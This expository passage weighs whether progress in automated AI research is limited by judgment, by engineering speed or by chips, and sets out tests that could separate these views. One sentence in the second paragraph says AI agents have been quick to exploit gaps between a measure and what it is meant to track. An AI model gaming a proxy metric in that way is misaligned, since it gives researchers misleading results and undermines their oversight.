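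Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, favors taking people out of the research cycle wherever a program can measure success. After he had tuned a GPT-2 training setup by hand for months, an agent working overnight found adjustments he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*. He concluded that researchers trust their intuition too much. If he is right, part of what people call taste is a way of coping with too few experiments, and systematic search will replace that part as running more experiments becomes easier. But Karpathy limits the claim to work with objective measures and says that AI is worse at "anything that feels softer".

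Whether automated engineering would be enough to sustain AI progress depends on how much of that progress consists of measurable improvements. Training loss, speed and cost are all measurable, and improving them can produce much more capable systems. A search on measurable goals might also find something with wider effects, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, without anyone having recognized its importance in advance. But someone would still have to notice when a measure had stopped tracking what matters, and agents have so far been quick to exploit the gap between the two.

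### If chips are the limit

On one view, automating either engineering or judgment would bring limited gains, because the pace of AI progress depends on how quickly companies can obtain chips and electricity. AI companies already use most of their research computing for experiments. One estimate for OpenAI in 2024 put the final training of released models at only about 10% of that computing. If agents propose ten times as many experiments, most will have to wait for computing power. Some experiments also have to be large, because a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one.

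Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how far research labor can make up for scarce computing. They fitted two versions of an economic model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The two versions gave conflicting answers, so the question can't yet be answered from the historical record.

A shortage of chips makes good experimental taste more valuable, because a laboratory that can run only one experiment in ten needs to pick the right one. Once AI does the engineering, the same chips will produce more progress if AI's taste keeps improving, though probably with diminishing returns. If its taste stays poor, automated engineering will mostly add to the experiments waiting for chips.

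Each pair of views differs on something that researchers could observe:

| Views compared | Observation that would separate them |
|---|---|
| Judgment is a lasting limit, or it follows general capability and training | Repeat shadow evaluations with each new model. Ratings that stay low while benchmark scores rise favor a lasting limit; ratings that rise as well favor the alternative. |
| Judgment is a lasting limit, or faster engineering is enough | See what improves while people still choose the problems. Gains confined to speed and cost favor a lasting limit; faster gains in hard-to-measure abilities suggest that engineering is enough. |
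| Judgment is a lasting limit, or chips are | Give a team twice as many chips and the same people and agents. Little extra progress points to judgment; much faster progress points to chips. |
| Judgment follows capability and is needed, or faster engineering is enough | Keep the coding agents and let an AI with better taste choose the projects. A large gain shows that taste was needed; a small one suggests that engineering had already done most of the work. |
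| Judgment follows capability, or chips are the limit either way | Repeat TasteVal's comparison in large training runs. If better taste still saves computing, it loosens the limit; if the savings vanish, chips remain the limit. |
| Faster engineering is enough, or chips are the limit | Give some teams more agents but no more chips. Faster progress favors engineering; longer queues with the same progress favor chips. |

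Only AI companies could run most of these tests at a realistic scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest assigning labor and computing power to teams at random, but note that this would be expensive. As a cheaper start, they propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both.
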